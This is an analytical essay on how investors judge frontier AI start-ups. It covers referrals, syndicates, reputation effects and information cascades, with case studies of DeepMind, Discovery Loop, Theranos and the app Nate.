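The abstract of the published version of *Gender, Race, and Entrepreneurship* recommends that future work on bias concentrate on networks and in-person meetings. The accelerator's records support studying networks more than meetings, since its judges showed the most favouritism when assessing founders on paper and none that the researchers could detect after the judges had met the founders as a group. But a partner who meets a founder alone has no colleagues there to question his impression.

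### How DeepMind found its first large investor

DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, got its first large investment through a chain of personal introductions. In 2010 its founders hoped to build AI with general intelligence, an aim that few investors took seriously. According to Millicosm's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, they went to America to look for money. Shane Legg took his co-founder Demis Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence. There he introduced Hassabis to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the dangers of advanced AI, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to the investor Peter Thiel.

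Hassabis also went to a cocktail party at Thiel's townhouse in San Francisco, where he spotted a chess board, according to The New York Times' *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023). He had been a chess prodigy, and Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023) reports that he arrived planning to use the game to impress Thiel. He talked to Thiel about a central tension in chess, and Thiel invited the founders back the next day to present their company. The investment was about $2.25 million.

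Thiel could learn only a little from the introduction. Yudkowsky had never run an AI laboratory and could not have known how well Hassabis would run one. He could vouch for the founders' interest in general intelligence, which was rare in 2010, and he had good reason not to waste Thiel's time because Thiel donated to his research institute. Thiel could learn even less about DeepMind's prospects from the conversation about chess, although it may have shown that Hassabis was clever and well prepared. It also gave Hassabis something in common with Thiel, who was a strong player. An outsider can't easily tell how much of Thiel's interest came from evidence and how much from affinity.

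Shortform (2026), summarising an interview with Mallaby, reports that Thiel encouraged the partners at his firm, Founders Fund, to make contrarian investments independently, and that one of them, Luke Nosek, championed DeepMind when most people considered AI a dead end. The accelerator's records offer some support for this kind of decision. By late 2012, according to a *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine* on the forum LessWrong, Thiel had stopped investing in DeepMind because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. The founders had most needed their introduction to him earlier, when hardly anyone else wanted to invest.

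DeepMind's success cannot show that such introductions generally lead to good investments. Nobody has published a list of the other founders who met Thiel at conferences and parties, or of the AI researchers who might have built something as good but didn't know Legg or Yudkowsky.

### Better information or a closed circle

The alumni study found that companies with a university link to their investor did better, and the accelerator study found that judges overrated founders from their own university. Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things. The accelerator's judges were reading about strangers, whereas venture partners choosing a company can telephone a former classmate. The alumni effect was strongest where the founder and investor had probably met or knew the same people. A shared university can help an investor who learns about a founder's work through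 it, but not one who only sees that she resembles him. An investor who confuses the two will feel equally confident in either case.

The better results of companies with a university link also do not rule out favouritism. Suppose an investor backs strangers only if he gives them at least a 6% chance of success, but accepts 4% from graduates of his own university. The strangers he backs have an average chance of 7%. He also backs five fellow graduates, two with a 20% chance and three with a 4% chance, for an average of just over 10%. The fellow graduates do better on average, even though he would have refused three of them if they had been strangers. To detect the favouritism, a researcher would have to compare the weakest founders he accepted from each group instead of the group averages.

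The evidence so far clearly shows that connections affect who gets funded, and the partner departures are the strongest support. It is plausible but less certain that connections improve investors' choices. None of these studies looked specifically at frontier AI, where a former colleague can know a great deal that a generalist cannot find out, and where a few laboratories supply many of the founders, referrers and early backers. A good referral is therefore probably more valuable in frontier AI than in venture capital as a whole, and not having one is probably a greater disadvantage.

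To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a venture firm's record of every founder it considered, including those it rejected. The record would have to show who introduced each founder, how that person knew the founder, and whether the introducer owned shares. Researchers would then have to follow both the funded and the rejected companies, and compare founders the firm only just accepted with those it only just rejected. They should measure success by revenue or independent technical tests instead of later funding.

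A firm could also test whether referrals are useful by giving all its partners the same file on each company, showing the referral to a random half of them, and asking everyone to estimate the company's chance of success. If the partners who saw the referral predicted more accurately, it gave them useful information. If they were only more optimistic, it gave the founder an unearned advantage. The firm could repeat the test with referrals from former colleagues, shareholders and university friends to learn which kinds are useful.

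## What it tells an investor that others are investing

Another investor's decision to join a round may look like stronger evidence that the company is good than a former colleague's introduction, because the investor is risking money rather than reputation. If he studied the company and liked it, his decision is a second opinion. He may also be good at helping young companies, so this one will do better with him as a shareholder. Or his name may attract engineers and customers, even if he knows little about the technology.

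A generalist should know which of these he is relying on. If he wants a second opinion, he needs to find out what the other investor checked. If he is counting on help, he needs to know how much time the other investor will give the company. Neither question matters much if the other investor's name alone attracts good staff.

### Second opinions

In *The Syndication of Venture Capital Investments* (1994), Josh Lerner looked for evidence of second opinions among investors in 271 private biotechnology companies. If investors form syndicates to check each other's judgement, they should be choosiest about partners in the first round, when they know least about the company. The results roughly fit this prediction. Experienced firms mostly shared first rounds with other experienced firms, and in later rounds they also let in less experienced ones. But they may also have chosen partners for their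 money and contacts, or to return favours.

As with referrals, a second opinion is most useful when the two investors judge independently. If the second firm approves whatever the first approves, its decision adds no information about the company.

Lerner also considered that venture firms may join a syndicate to impress limited partners. Firms show their past investments when they raise a new fund, and a stake in a famous company looks good even if they bought it late. When experienced firms in his sample first invested in a later round, the company was usually doing well already. So a generalist who sees a famous firm join a company's third round may learn only that the company has done well so far, which he could have guessed from the price.

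Existing investors know more than newcomers because they have watched the company from the inside, but they may want newcomers to overpay. An investor who owns 20% of a company and buys none of the new shares gains if those shares sell for too much. If he buys 20% of them, he still owns 20% afterwards whatever the price, and his loss from overpaying cancels his gain as an owner. Lerner found that existing investors' stakes often did stay about constant from round to round. A generalist should therefore ask whether the earlier investors are buying enough new shares to maintain their stakes. If they aren't, they may know something bad about the company, or their fund may have run out of money.

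### Help from the other investor

*Venture-Capital Syndication*, by James Brander, Raphael Amit and Werner Antweiler (2002), sets out a way to test whether venture firms invest together to get a second opinion or to give companies more help. Suppose a firm funds excellent proposals alone, rejects poor ones, and asks another firm about doubtful ones. The syndicated companies would then be doubtful cases that the second firm also favoured, and on average they should do worse than those the first firm funded alone. If firms syndicate because two investors can help a company more than one can, the syndicated companies should do better.

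In Canadian data, syndicated investments had higher returns. Brander and his co-authors conclude that help from the extra investors is a better explanation than second opinions. But the result only counts against the idea that firms consult others just when they are in doubt. If firms asked for a second opinion on every large investment, or if several firms crowded into a company because it was obviously promising, syndicated companies would do better even if the extra investors never helped them.

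Better evidence that investors help comes from *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* (2016), in which Shai Bernstein, Xavier Giroud and Richard Townsend studied companies whose investors could reach them more quickly after an airline opened a new route. These companies then produced more patents and were more likely to go public. The investors had already chosen the companies, so better selection could not explain the change.

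How much an investor helps a company depends on which person provides the help. Jackson and Strebulaev cite research in which the venture capitalist on a company's board explained about 12% of the variation in whether companies went public, and mattered far more than that person's firm. Some of this will reflect which companies each person picked. Even so, a generalist hoping to benefit from another investor's help should ask which partner will join the board and how many other boards that partner sits on.

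### The pull of a famous name

An investor's name can help a company even if the investor never visits. Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues (2022), in *Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors’ Reputation?*, measured this with an experiment on AngelList's website for start-up jobs. From February to April 2020, the site attached badges to some companies in its search results. One badge marked companies funded by any of 23 leading investors and named a famous company the investor had also backed. A company funded by Kleiner Perkins carried the words "Same Investor as Amazon". Another badge marked companies that had raised money in the past six months.

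AngelList showed each badge to a random half of its users, so the same company appeared with the badge to some job seekers and without it to others. The sample covered 8,187 job seekers and 17,069 start-ups. The investor badge raised the chance of a click by 0.54 percentage points, or 30% of the usual rate for such companies, and the chance of a completed application by 0.29 points, or 67%. The badge for recent funding had no significant effect, so job seekers seem to have cared about who had invested, not just whether anyone had.

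The investor badge raised clicks by 0.94 points for companies that had not yet raised a Series B round and by 0.33 points for those that had. This makes sense, because job seekers know less about younger companies. The additional applicants don't seem to have been weaker. People with more experience or degrees from better universities responded to the badge about as much as everyone else, and companies were about as willing to talk to applicants who had seen it as to those who had not.

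AngelList could not see who was eventually hired, and some users may have been responding to the word "Amazon" instead of to the investor. The researchers had some evidence against the second possibility. Some investors shared a badge (four had "Same Investor as Facebook"), and job seekers generally responded differently to different investors with the same badge. Experienced investors, by contrast, ignored the names of existing backers in the earlier AngelList experiment.

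Founders are willing to sell shares for less to an investor with a good reputation. David Hsu (2004), in *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation?*, studied start-ups that had received several offers and found that investors with a high reputation bought shares at a discount of 10% to 14%. A generalist without that reputation may get the same discount by joining a round that such an investor leads.

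### Does fame make an investor more successful?

Each year *Forbes* magazine's Midas List ranks 100 top investors, and Jackson and Strebulaev used it to test whether fame itself improves an investor's results. They reconstructed the ranking from records of deals, then compared investors who unexpectedly made the list, given their deals, with those who unexpectedly missed it. The comparison covered the three years before and the three years after each list.

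After the list came out, the surprise entrants became 5.5 percentage points more likely in a given year to back a company that later succeeded, a relative increase of about a tenth. They also backed more companies that later reached a valuation of $5 billion. The researchers also compared the five lowest-ranked investors on the list with the five they thought had just missed it. Making the list raised the chance of backing a future $5 billion company by 14.3 percentage points, which is more than the average chance in that group, but made no difference on the broader measure of success.

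The near-miss test is less precise than it sounds, because *Forbes* doesn't publish the names of the people who came just below 100th. The researchers' own ranking put only about 31% of those whom *Forbes* had placed between 91st and 100th in its top 100, so some of the investors they counted as near misses may not have been close. *Forbes* also collects information directly from venture firms, so an unexpected place on the list could reflect facts the researchers didn't have. That is less of a worry because the two groups had similar trends before publication.

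The companies that investors had already backed when they joined the Midas List did no better afterwards. If being on the list drew engineers and customers to an investor's companies, these older companies should have benefited too. Jackson and Strebulaev conclude that fame mainly gives investors access to better companies. The AngelList result can still be right, because a job seeker may recognise the investor behind Amazon but not the one ranked 97th on the list, whom a founder choosing between investors is more likely to know.

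A generalist should be careful about treating a star investor's record as proof of good judgement, since some of that record is due to founders wanting the star's money. Others learn less from his decision to invest if he was offered a place in a popular round than if he found an unknown company and studied it.

### How copying starts

Investors who watch each other can all make the same mistake, even if each of them is behaving sensibly. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch (1992) explained why in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. An information cascade is a run of identical decisions in which later people copy earlier ones and ignore what they know themselves.

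Suppose half of all companies are good and half are bad, and each investor forms a private view that is right 70% of the time. The investors decide in order, and each can see what the earlier ones did but not why. The first investor follows his own view. If the second investor's view matches his choice, she does the same. If it doesn't, the two views cancel out, and she tosses a coin.

Suppose the first two investors both invest. The third investor knows that the first liked the company and that the second probably did. If he dislikes it, there is still a 57% chance that it is good, so he invests anyway. He would also invest if he liked it, so the fourth investor learns nothing from his decision and faces the same choice. Everyone after that invests too. If the first two both decline, everyone after them declines for the same reason.

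| First two decisions | Chance if the company is good | Chance if the company is bad | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both invest | 59.5% | 19.5% | Everyone else invests |
| One invests and one declines | 21% | 21% | The third investor starts afresh |
| Both decline | 19.5% | 59.5% | Everyone else declines |

For a good company, the chance that the first two investors both invest is 0.7 × 0.85, or 59.5%. The first has to like the company, and the second has to either like it (70%) or dislike it but invest because of the coin toss (15%). The chance that both decline is 0.3 × 0.65, or 19.5%. When one invests and the other declines, the third investor can tell that their views were opposite, so he is in the same position as the first. A cascade therefore starts sooner or later, and the share of cascades in which investors wrongly decline is 19.5 ÷ (59.5 + 19.5), or about 25%.

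The hundredth investor in such a run has a 75% chance of being right, hardly better than the 70% he would have had alone. If eleven investors wrote down their private views before talking to each other and then took a majority vote, the majority would be right 92% of the time. A hundred investments in a cascade have a likelihood ratio of about 3, because only the first two or so decisions carried any information. Three independent approvals would have a ratio of almost 13.

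A respected lead investor can start a cascade even faster. If everyone believes that the first investor is right 80% of the time, all the others will follow him whatever they think themselves. This is reasonable if the belief is correct, since only 20% of such cascades would be wrong. But if his reputation comes from access to popular deals and he is actually right 60% of the time, 40% of the cascades will be wrong, and none of the later investors will have used their own judgement to correct him.

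Cascades are also fragile. Suppose a hundred investors have backed a company and somebody then publishes an unfavourable test that is no more reliable than one investor's private view. That is enough to stop the copying. The next investor will follow his own view of the company, because the hundred investments rested on so little evidence.

Unlike the investors in the model, real investors can ask each other for reasons, although rivals may not answer honestly. They also pay different prices. If the price rises after each investment, an investor with an unfavourable view may decide that the company is too expensive, and others can then learn something about his view from his refusal. Prices often rise between rounds, but investors in the same round generally pay the price that the lead negotiated. Copying is therefore probably most dangerous within a round.

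Venture capital is worse than the model in one respect, because refusals are usually private. Suppose a founder with a bad company approaches ten investors who decide independently, and each has a 30% chance of wrongly liking it. She has an 85% chance of getting at least two to say yes. She can then name those who agreed to an eleventh investor, who doesn't know how many others declined.

### Discovery Loop's seed round

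Jeff Dean's company Discovery Loop, whose four founders all came from Google, closed a $1.2 billion seed round in December 2026. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean’s AI startup* (2026). Lightspeed, Kleiner Perkins, Doerr Capital, Google's parent company Alphabet and more than 200 individuals also invested. The company did not disclose its valuation. *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites an August report of talks at a valuation of about $10 billion, which would give the investors roughly a tenth of the company.

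The company wants AI agents to propose experiments, run them, learn from the results and try again, with thousands of experiments running at once. It is starting with machine-learning research. Oriol Vinyals, one of the founders, has said that current models are not very strong at coming up with new ideas to try, according to The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4*. No investor, however famous or close to the founders, could have known whether the company can fix this weakness.

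Radical and Khosla agreed to lead the round when the company had no product, no office and no staff beyond its founders. Radical's co-founder Jordan Jacobs had seen the founders' slides only a few weeks before the launch. In *Radical Reads*, he called them "perhaps the most pedigreed AI founding team ever". In *Our Investment in Discovery Loop*, Jacobs and Rosenberg gave the firm's reasons for investing, most of which concern systems the founders had built at Google. Such posts are partly advertising, and Radical may have made checks it didn't describe.

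Jacobs can judge these founders better than a generalist can, because he used to run a deep-learning company, Layer 6. He also joined Discovery Loop's board, so he is committing time as well as money. His decision to invest therefore reflects an informed opinion of the founders and some promise of help. A generalist already impressed by Dean's record shouldn't treat Radical's investment as fully independent evidence, because Radical was impressed by the same record.

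The founders also chose their investors. They pitched to a handful of firms, and Dean wrote at the launch that they were "delighted to have selected" the two leads. When a company can pick from several willing firms, the list of investors partly reflects whom the founders liked. Dean also described the round as oversubscribed, meaning investors offered more money than the company accepted. That shows strong demand, but may overstate it, because investors who expect to get less than they ask for have a reason to ask for more.

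Among the individuals, Dean named seven:

- the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li and Raquel Urtasun
- the computer scientists John Hennessy and Vint Cerf
- the biochemist Jennifer Doudna

At least four of the seven (Hinton, Li, Hennessy and Cerf) have worked for Google or sat on Alphabet's board. This makes them more useful as referees for the founders, because some have seen the founders' work first-hand, but less independent of each other and of Alphabet.

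Several have other connections to the round. Radical Ventures' *Radical Talks* describes Hinton and Dean as longtime collaborators and friends. Jacobs and Hinton helped to found the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, according to PSP Investments' *Complementary Portfolio*. Li is Radical's scientific partner, and Radical has invested in her company, World Labs. Vinyals has joined LeCun's new venture fund. A generalist therefore can't treat each name as a separate judgement, although none of these connections is improper and leading AI researchers would be expected to know each other.

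| Investor | What the investor could know | Other possible reasons to invest |
|---|---|---|
| Radical Ventures | The founders' plan and reputation, judged by a partner who has run an AI company | A famous company helps a venture firm attract founders and limited partners |
| Alphabet | How the founders worked, over as long as 27 years | Cloud business, joint research and good relations with former staff |
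| Hinton | The founders' research and how they work with others | Friendship with Dean and an old connection to Jacobs |
| LeCun | Whether the research plan is plausible | Vinyals's role in his fund |
| Doudna | Whether biologists would want automated experiments | Interest in the company's aims |

### What a small personal stake proves

The company hasn't said how much each individual invested. If the 200 individuals supplied 5% of the round, or $60 million, the average would be $300,000. A researcher worth $30 million who invested that much would be risking 1% of her wealth, and in return she might get updates on interesting research and a closer connection to people she admires. She could reasonably invest even if she thought the company would probably fail, especially if she would make 20 times her money if it succeeded.

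She also has little reason to check the company carefully. If a technical review costs $100,000, that is a third of her stake, but only about 0.03% of a $300 million investment by a large firm. Most small investors will sensibly rely on the lead investor, so 200 of them may together have done less checking than one large one.

Even a small stake is informative when the investor knows the founders. Hinton would probably not publicly back people he considered dishonest or incompetent, because it could embarrass him later. His investment is like a referral with a modest amount of money attached. It is good evidence that the founders are capable, but poor evidence that a $10 billion valuation is reasonable.

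The founders of Discovery Loop announced the venture firms and Alphabet as investors in August, before the round had closed. Anyone who joined between then and December could see those names and may have invested because of them. A generalist should probably treat the company's more than 200 investors as two or three independent opinions, almost entirely about the founders.

### Former employers and suppliers

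Alphabet's investment is harder to interpret than anyone else's. Alphabet employed the founders for many years and, unlike outsiders, knows which of their projects failed, what their colleagues thought of them and how much of Google's success was due to them. If Alphabet were an ordinary investor, its decision to invest would be very strong evidence about the team.

But Alphabet has other reasons to invest. Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Google would be a founding investor and "Cloud partner" and would collaborate with the new company on research into machine-learning systems. Google is supplying the computing power for the company's first year, so it can gain from sales and from the research even if its shares in the company prove a poor investment. It may also want to own part of a possible rival and stay on good terms with people it might want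 to hire again.

Alphabet may have decided not to keep the project in-house because it doubted the idea, but the founders may also have insisted on leaving. Outsiders can't tell which, so Alphabet's investment is better evidence of its opinion of the people than of the plan.

Chipmakers also invest in companies that need their products. Nvidia and AMD both backed Recursive Superintelligence, which aims to build AI that improves itself. The company raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion when it had fewer than 30 employees and no product, as The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026) reported.

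A supplier can afford to pay more for shares than an ordinary investor can. Suppose a chipmaker keeps 70 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of making the chips. It invests $100 million in a start-up, which spends all of it on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker gets $70 million back as gross profit, so it has in effect paid $30 million for shares priced at $100 million. If the shares are later worth $40 million, the chipmaker has made $10 million, while a venture firm that invested $100 million at the same price has lost $60 million.

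This works only if the investment leads to additional sales. The chipmaker gains no sales if the start-up would have bought the same chips with somebody else's money. If chips are so scarce that another customer would have taken them, the $70 million isn't a benefit of the investment either. In either case, the chipmaker may have invested only because it expects the shares to rise.

A supplier may also have useful information. A chipmaker's engineers can see how well a customer uses its hardware, and they talk to most of the customer's competitors. Its investment may also help a young company by getting it chips sooner. A generalist should ask whether the supplier paid in cash or in credit for its own products, whether the start-up has promised to buy from it and, most importantly, whether an investor with nothing to sell the start-up agreed to the same price.

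### Theranos

Theranos, a Californian company that said it could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood, shows what can happen when each backer relies on the others. In a 2018 complaint, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that the company and its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, had raised more than $700 million by misleading investors. According to the SEC, Theranos told investors that it would have over $100 million of revenue in 2014 but had little more than $100,000. Its own machine could do only a few tests, and the company ran most patients' tests on other manufacturers' equipment. Holmes settled the SEC's case without admitting or denying the allegations, but in 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors.

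Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, was a director of Theranos. His lawyer, Daniel Mosley, testified at Elizabeth Holmes's trial that he had learned about the company through Kissinger. Mosley invested about $6 million and introduced Theranos to the Walton, DeVos and Cox families, who put in about $350 million between them. All three families had come through a lawyer for one of the company's directors, but an outsider who saw their names might have counted three separate decisions by very rich families with professional advisers.

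Lisa Peterson, who handled the DeVos family's investment of about $100 million, testified that her office had been afraid that Holmes would shut it out of the deal if it asked too much. A venture firm competing for a place in a popular round can hold back questions for the same reason.

Theranos also misled investors with reports that looked like independent assessments. Holmes admitted in court that she had added the logos of the drug companies Pfizer and Schering-Plough to reports Theranos had written. A Pfizer scientist had examined Theranos's work in 2008 and advised against working with the company, but Pfizer had no reason to publish that conclusion, so investors never heard about it. A call to Pfizer might have exposed the problem.

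Theranos also deceived PFM, an investment firm that knew the healthcare industry and questioned the company much more closely before investing about $96 million. PFM relied largely on the company's own answers and documents. To find out whether the machine worked, an investor would have needed to send samples from the same patients to both Theranos and an independent laboratory and compare the results.

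## Checking the technology directly

Investors can test an AI product directly, as they could have tested Theranos's machine, but the test is worth little if the founder can prepare for it. Before one venture fund invested $4 million in Nate, an American shopping app, an employee of the fund tried the product and it worked. The US government now alleges that people were doing the work that the founder said AI did.

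### How Nate passed an investor's test

Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that his app used AI to buy things from any online shop. A customer buying shoes would tap a button, and the software would choose the size, enter the address and card details, and place the order. The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that contractors, mostly in the Philippines, placed the orders by hand. Prosecutors have also charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud. He pleaded not guilty, and the criminal case was still at an early stage in June 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026).

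The fund's employee tried the app and rightly asked how often a human had to get involved. In February 2020 Saniger replied that, looking at "the automation piece only", between 93% and 97% of purchases succeeded, and more than 99% on the sites that mattered most. He gave the automation's success rate but not the share of orders it handled, which the SEC alleges was close to zero. The fund invested in April 2020 and put in another $5.4 million in the Series A round, which closed in June 2021 and raised about $34 million. That month, an employee told Saniger that Nate's automation rate was "essentially zero".

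The trial purchase could not show whether software or a person had placed the order, because the shoes would arrive either way. Saniger also allegedly kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a list of investors' email addresses so that staff could complete those investors' orders promptly.

From July 2020 anyone could use the app, so an investor could have placed orders from accounts that Nate could not link to him and timed them. Saniger had told another fund that an order took ten seconds on average, and a person filling in forms needs much longer. Placing many orders at once would have revealed even more. If 20 contractors need three minutes per order, 200 simultaneous orders will keep them busy for half an hour, whereas software can process many orders in parallel. A delay would have contradicted the ten-second claim, though it would not have proved that people were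 doing the work, since software can be slow too.

The seed investors could not have done this, because only selected users had the app at that point, but they could have asked for records. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Nate had a dashboard showing its automation rate, and that Saniger restricted access to it on the pretext that the data were a trade secret. The contractors' wages should also have appeared in the accounts. A company could label such wages "customer support", but an investor who knows nothing about machine learning can still compare them with the number of orders. If the two rise in step, the investor has good reason to doubt the automation.

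Nate closed in January 2023, seven months after a news article questioned its use of AI, and its investors lost tens of millions of dollars.

### What each check can reveal

Nate had a product that investors could test, but many new AI laboratories raise far more money with only a research plan, which rules out some checks and makes others less informative.

| Check | If the company has a working product | If it has only a research plan |
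|---|---|---|
| Run the model on unseen tasks | How often it works, how fast and at what cost | Nothing, unless the founders run a small experiment |
| Read code and training records | Who built what, and how many attempts failed | Very little, because earlier work belongs to former employers |
| Hire an expert | Whether the results are plausible and new | Whether the plan conflicts with known results or its own budget |
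| Call former colleagues | Who solved the hard problems | What the founder contributed before and how good her judgement was |
| Talk to users | Whether they rely on the product and would pay for it | What customers would want if the research succeeded |

**Unseen tasks.** The investor, or someone he pays, should write the test tasks after the company has finished training its model, because the model may have trained on published test questions. He should give the same tasks to models that anyone can rent, since a start-up's model that solves 80% of them is not worth much if a cheap public model solves 82%. He should also record the cost of each answer, because a company can improve its results by making a hundred attempts at every task and keeping the best. He can ask to see the model run on a computer with no outside connection, to check that the start-up isn't secretly passing the tasks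 to another company's model or to a person.

A short test can mislead an investor. A model that fails 5% of tasks has a 36% chance of completing 20 without a mistake, and about a 5% chance of completing 60.

A test on the investor's own data also protects against invented results. Quinn Emanuel describes the case of Kubient, whose software was supposed to detect fake views of online advertisements. Kubient told investors that the software prevented far more fraud than rival products, but the SEC alleged that the company had analysed no actual data to support the claim. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty in a related criminal case. An investor could have given Kubient a set of views to classify, already knowing which were fake.

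The history of changes to a company's code shows who wrote each part, which helps an investor find out how much a founder contributed. Training records show how many versions of a model the team tried before the one it presented. If a team trains 40 equally good models whose test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best score will beat the average by about two points. The investor can remove this advantage by testing the chosen model again on new tasks.

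Founders with only a plan have no such records to show. Their best evidence may be unpublished results from a former employer, which they usually have no right to disclose, but they can often run a small experiment. If they believe their method improves with more computing power, they can train three small models, each with ten times the computing power of the one before, and write down the error rate they expect from a fourth before they train it. If the error rate falls from 40% to 32% and then to 25.6%, a drop of a fifth each time, they should predict about 20.5% for the fourth. If the full-sized model would cost $100 million and need a thousand times as much computing power as the fourth, the fourth would cost about $100,000.

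A correct prediction is useful evidence that the founders understand their method, but it does not prove that the trend will continue for another three steps of the same size. Founders and investors are both uncertain about that, and no amount of checking will remove the uncertainty.

**Experts.** An expert may know that another team tried the idea and gave up, or may calculate that the plan needs ten times as many chips as the budget allows. Experts are much less useful for predicting whether an untested idea will work. The best-informed people often work at competing laboratories. Confidentiality agreements prevent them from describing unpublished failures, and they may have their own reasons to praise or dismiss a rival. Investors should also find experts themselves, because an expert suggested by the founder is in effect a reference for the company. An investor will probably learn more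 by asking which claims the expert doubts, and what result would change the expert's mind, than by asking whether the company is good.

When a company has no technology yet, an investor can check little besides its people, so calls to the founder's former colleagues are probably the most useful. He should include some people whom the founder did not list as references. He can ask about particular events, such as a project she decided to stop and whether she turned out to be right.

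**Users.** Customers can tell an investor whether they still use a product after the free trial and whether they trust its output enough to stop checking it, but they often can't say how it works. A satisfied Nate customer, for example, would not have known whether software or a person had placed her order.

### Does technical expertise help?

Many of these checks work only if the investor understands the answers, so a firm might reasonably hire partners with technical training. Aggarwal, Kryscynski and Singh (2015), in *Evaluating Venture Technical Competence in Venture Capitalist Investment Decisions*, studied 33 venture investors and 308 companies that had asked them for Series A money. Companies the investors rated highly were more likely to get funded, and a company's actual technical competence predicted whether it later failed. An investor who overrates a team's technical competence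 is therefore more likely to back a company that fails.

Investors with more technical competence made smaller errors in judging companies. But investors also gave higher ratings to companies whose technical competence was similar to their own, other things being equal, and this distorted their judgement.

The two effects matter differently when a firm asks several people. Suppose a company deserves 60 points out of 100. Generalists might give it anywhere from 40 to 80, with an average of 60, while specialists who share the founders' background might give it between 63 and 73. Most of these specialists will be closer to the right score than a generalist at either end of the range. But a large group of generalists will average about 60, and a large group of these specialists will average about 68, because asking more people with the same bias does not remove it.

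Specialists' bias towards their own approach is a particular danger in frontier AI. Someone who has spent ten years on reinforcement learning is well placed to judge a reinforcement-learning company, but is also more likely than most to believe the approach will succeed. An investor can reduce this bias by also asking a specialist who favours a competing approach.

Scott, Shu and Lubynsky (2020), in *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, studied how well 251 experienced entrepreneurs, investors and executives could judge 537 young ventures from written descriptions, without meeting the founders. The evaluators could pick out better ventures in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, but not in consumer products, consumer web and mobile services, or business software.

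An earlier version, *Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?* (2015), describes the setting and gives more detailed results for a sample of 652 ventures. The evaluators were volunteer mentors at a free service for entrepreneurs connected to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Whenever a new venture joined, the staff sent all active mentors a short summary in a standard format. It covered the business model, the technology, the intended customers and the current problems, but contained little about the founders. Each mentor then decided whether to offer help, and on average mentors offered it to fewer than 5% of the ventures they read about.

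This arrangement solves a problem in most studies of investors, which is that an investor's approval brings money that can itself make a company succeed. At MIT, founders never learned how many mentors had shown interest, and each venture started with two to four mentors regardless of how many had volunteered. A venture therefore gained little direct advantage from interesting twelve mentors instead of six.

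About 22.4% of the ventures went on to sell a product or service regularly. Ventures that attracted one standard deviation more interest than average were 3.8 percentage points more likely to do so. The relationship was strong in the research-intensive sectors, especially for ventures that came out of academic research or had applied for patents or similar protection. It was weak and statistically insignificant in the other sectors.

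The difference between sectors may help explain why investors give the team so much weight. Most companies in the AngelList experiment worked in information technology, and Scott and colleagues suggest that earlier results about the importance of founders may apply mainly to such companies. If a written description of a software idea reveals little about its prospects, investors have to look at something else, such as the team. Healthcare investors rank the product about as highly as the team, possibly because the descriptions they read are more informative.

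A frontier AI laboratory is hard to place in either group because its product is software but, like a drug company, it spends years on research before it has much to sell. Many of the software ventures in the MIT sample, which joined between 2005 and 2012, planned websites or mobile apps whose success depended largely on whether people liked them. A plan for a new training method, like one for a medical device, contains claims that an expert can compare with earlier research. That is a reason to hope the more encouraging result applies to AI laboratories, but nobody has tested it. Reaching regular sales is also a much lower standard than becoming an outlier.

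### Experts alone and mentors in a group

The MIT researchers also found that much of the group's ability to predict success came from the interest of mentors with little or no experience in a venture's industry, not from that of industry experts. Similarly, interest from mentors without a doctorate strongly predicted success, while interest from mentors with one did not. These findings appear to contradict Aggarwal and his co-authors.

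Scott and colleagues warn against concluding that expertise makes an individual's judgement worse. Only a small proportion of the mentors had a doctorate or experience in the relevant industry, so the experts' combined opinion came from fewer people and luck affected it more. The researchers think the predictions worked because the method combined the views of a large and varied group.

A calculation shows how both studies can be right. Suppose a generalist judges a company correctly 65% of the time, an expert does so 75% of the time, and everyone judges independently.

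| Who decides | Chance of a correct decision |
|---|---|
| One generalist | 65% |
| One expert | 75% |
| Majority of nine generalists | 83% |
| Majority of three experts | 84% |

Each expert is a better judge than each generalist, as Aggarwal and colleagues would expect, but nine generalists together beat one expert. Three experts do about as well as the nine generalists. The calculation depends on people judging independently. The MIT mentors came closer to this than most investors do, because each mentor decided from the summary alone.

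The studies also measured different things. Aggarwal and his co-authors compared investors' ratings with the companies' technical competence, whereas the MIT researchers looked at whether ventures reached regular sales. A scientist may correctly see that a device will work and still not know whether hospitals will buy it. The mentors also had only a short summary in plain English, which gives an expert much less of an advantage over other readers than code, test results and a conversation with the engineers would.

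A generalist investor should therefore ask experts narrow technical questions and ask a wider group whether the business will succeed. The investor should collect each person's answer before they discuss the questions with one another.

### Why investors skip checks

Investors often do few technical checks, even though these may be useful. In *Due Diligence and the Allocation of Venture Capital*, Fu and Taylor (2024) looked for an explanation in anonymous location data from mobile phones near the offices of venture firms and start-ups in the United States. They assumed that a phone belonged to an employee if it appeared near an office on at least five working days a month in two months. They counted a possible meeting when an investor's phone spent at least ten minutes near a start-up's office, or the other way round.

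They added up the hours of such meetings in the 18 months before each of about 22,000 investments made between 2018 and early 2023. They included only lead investors who were new to the company, partly because the other members of a syndicate typically do little or no due diligence. The phones recorded no meeting in 95% of deals. Some of those investors invested without a visit, but others will have met the founders by video or in a restaurant, or had phones that were not sharing their location. When the phones did record a meeting, the total averaged 32 hours, with a median of about four. An earlier survey found that all due diligence took 118 hours per deal, so the phones captured only part of the work.

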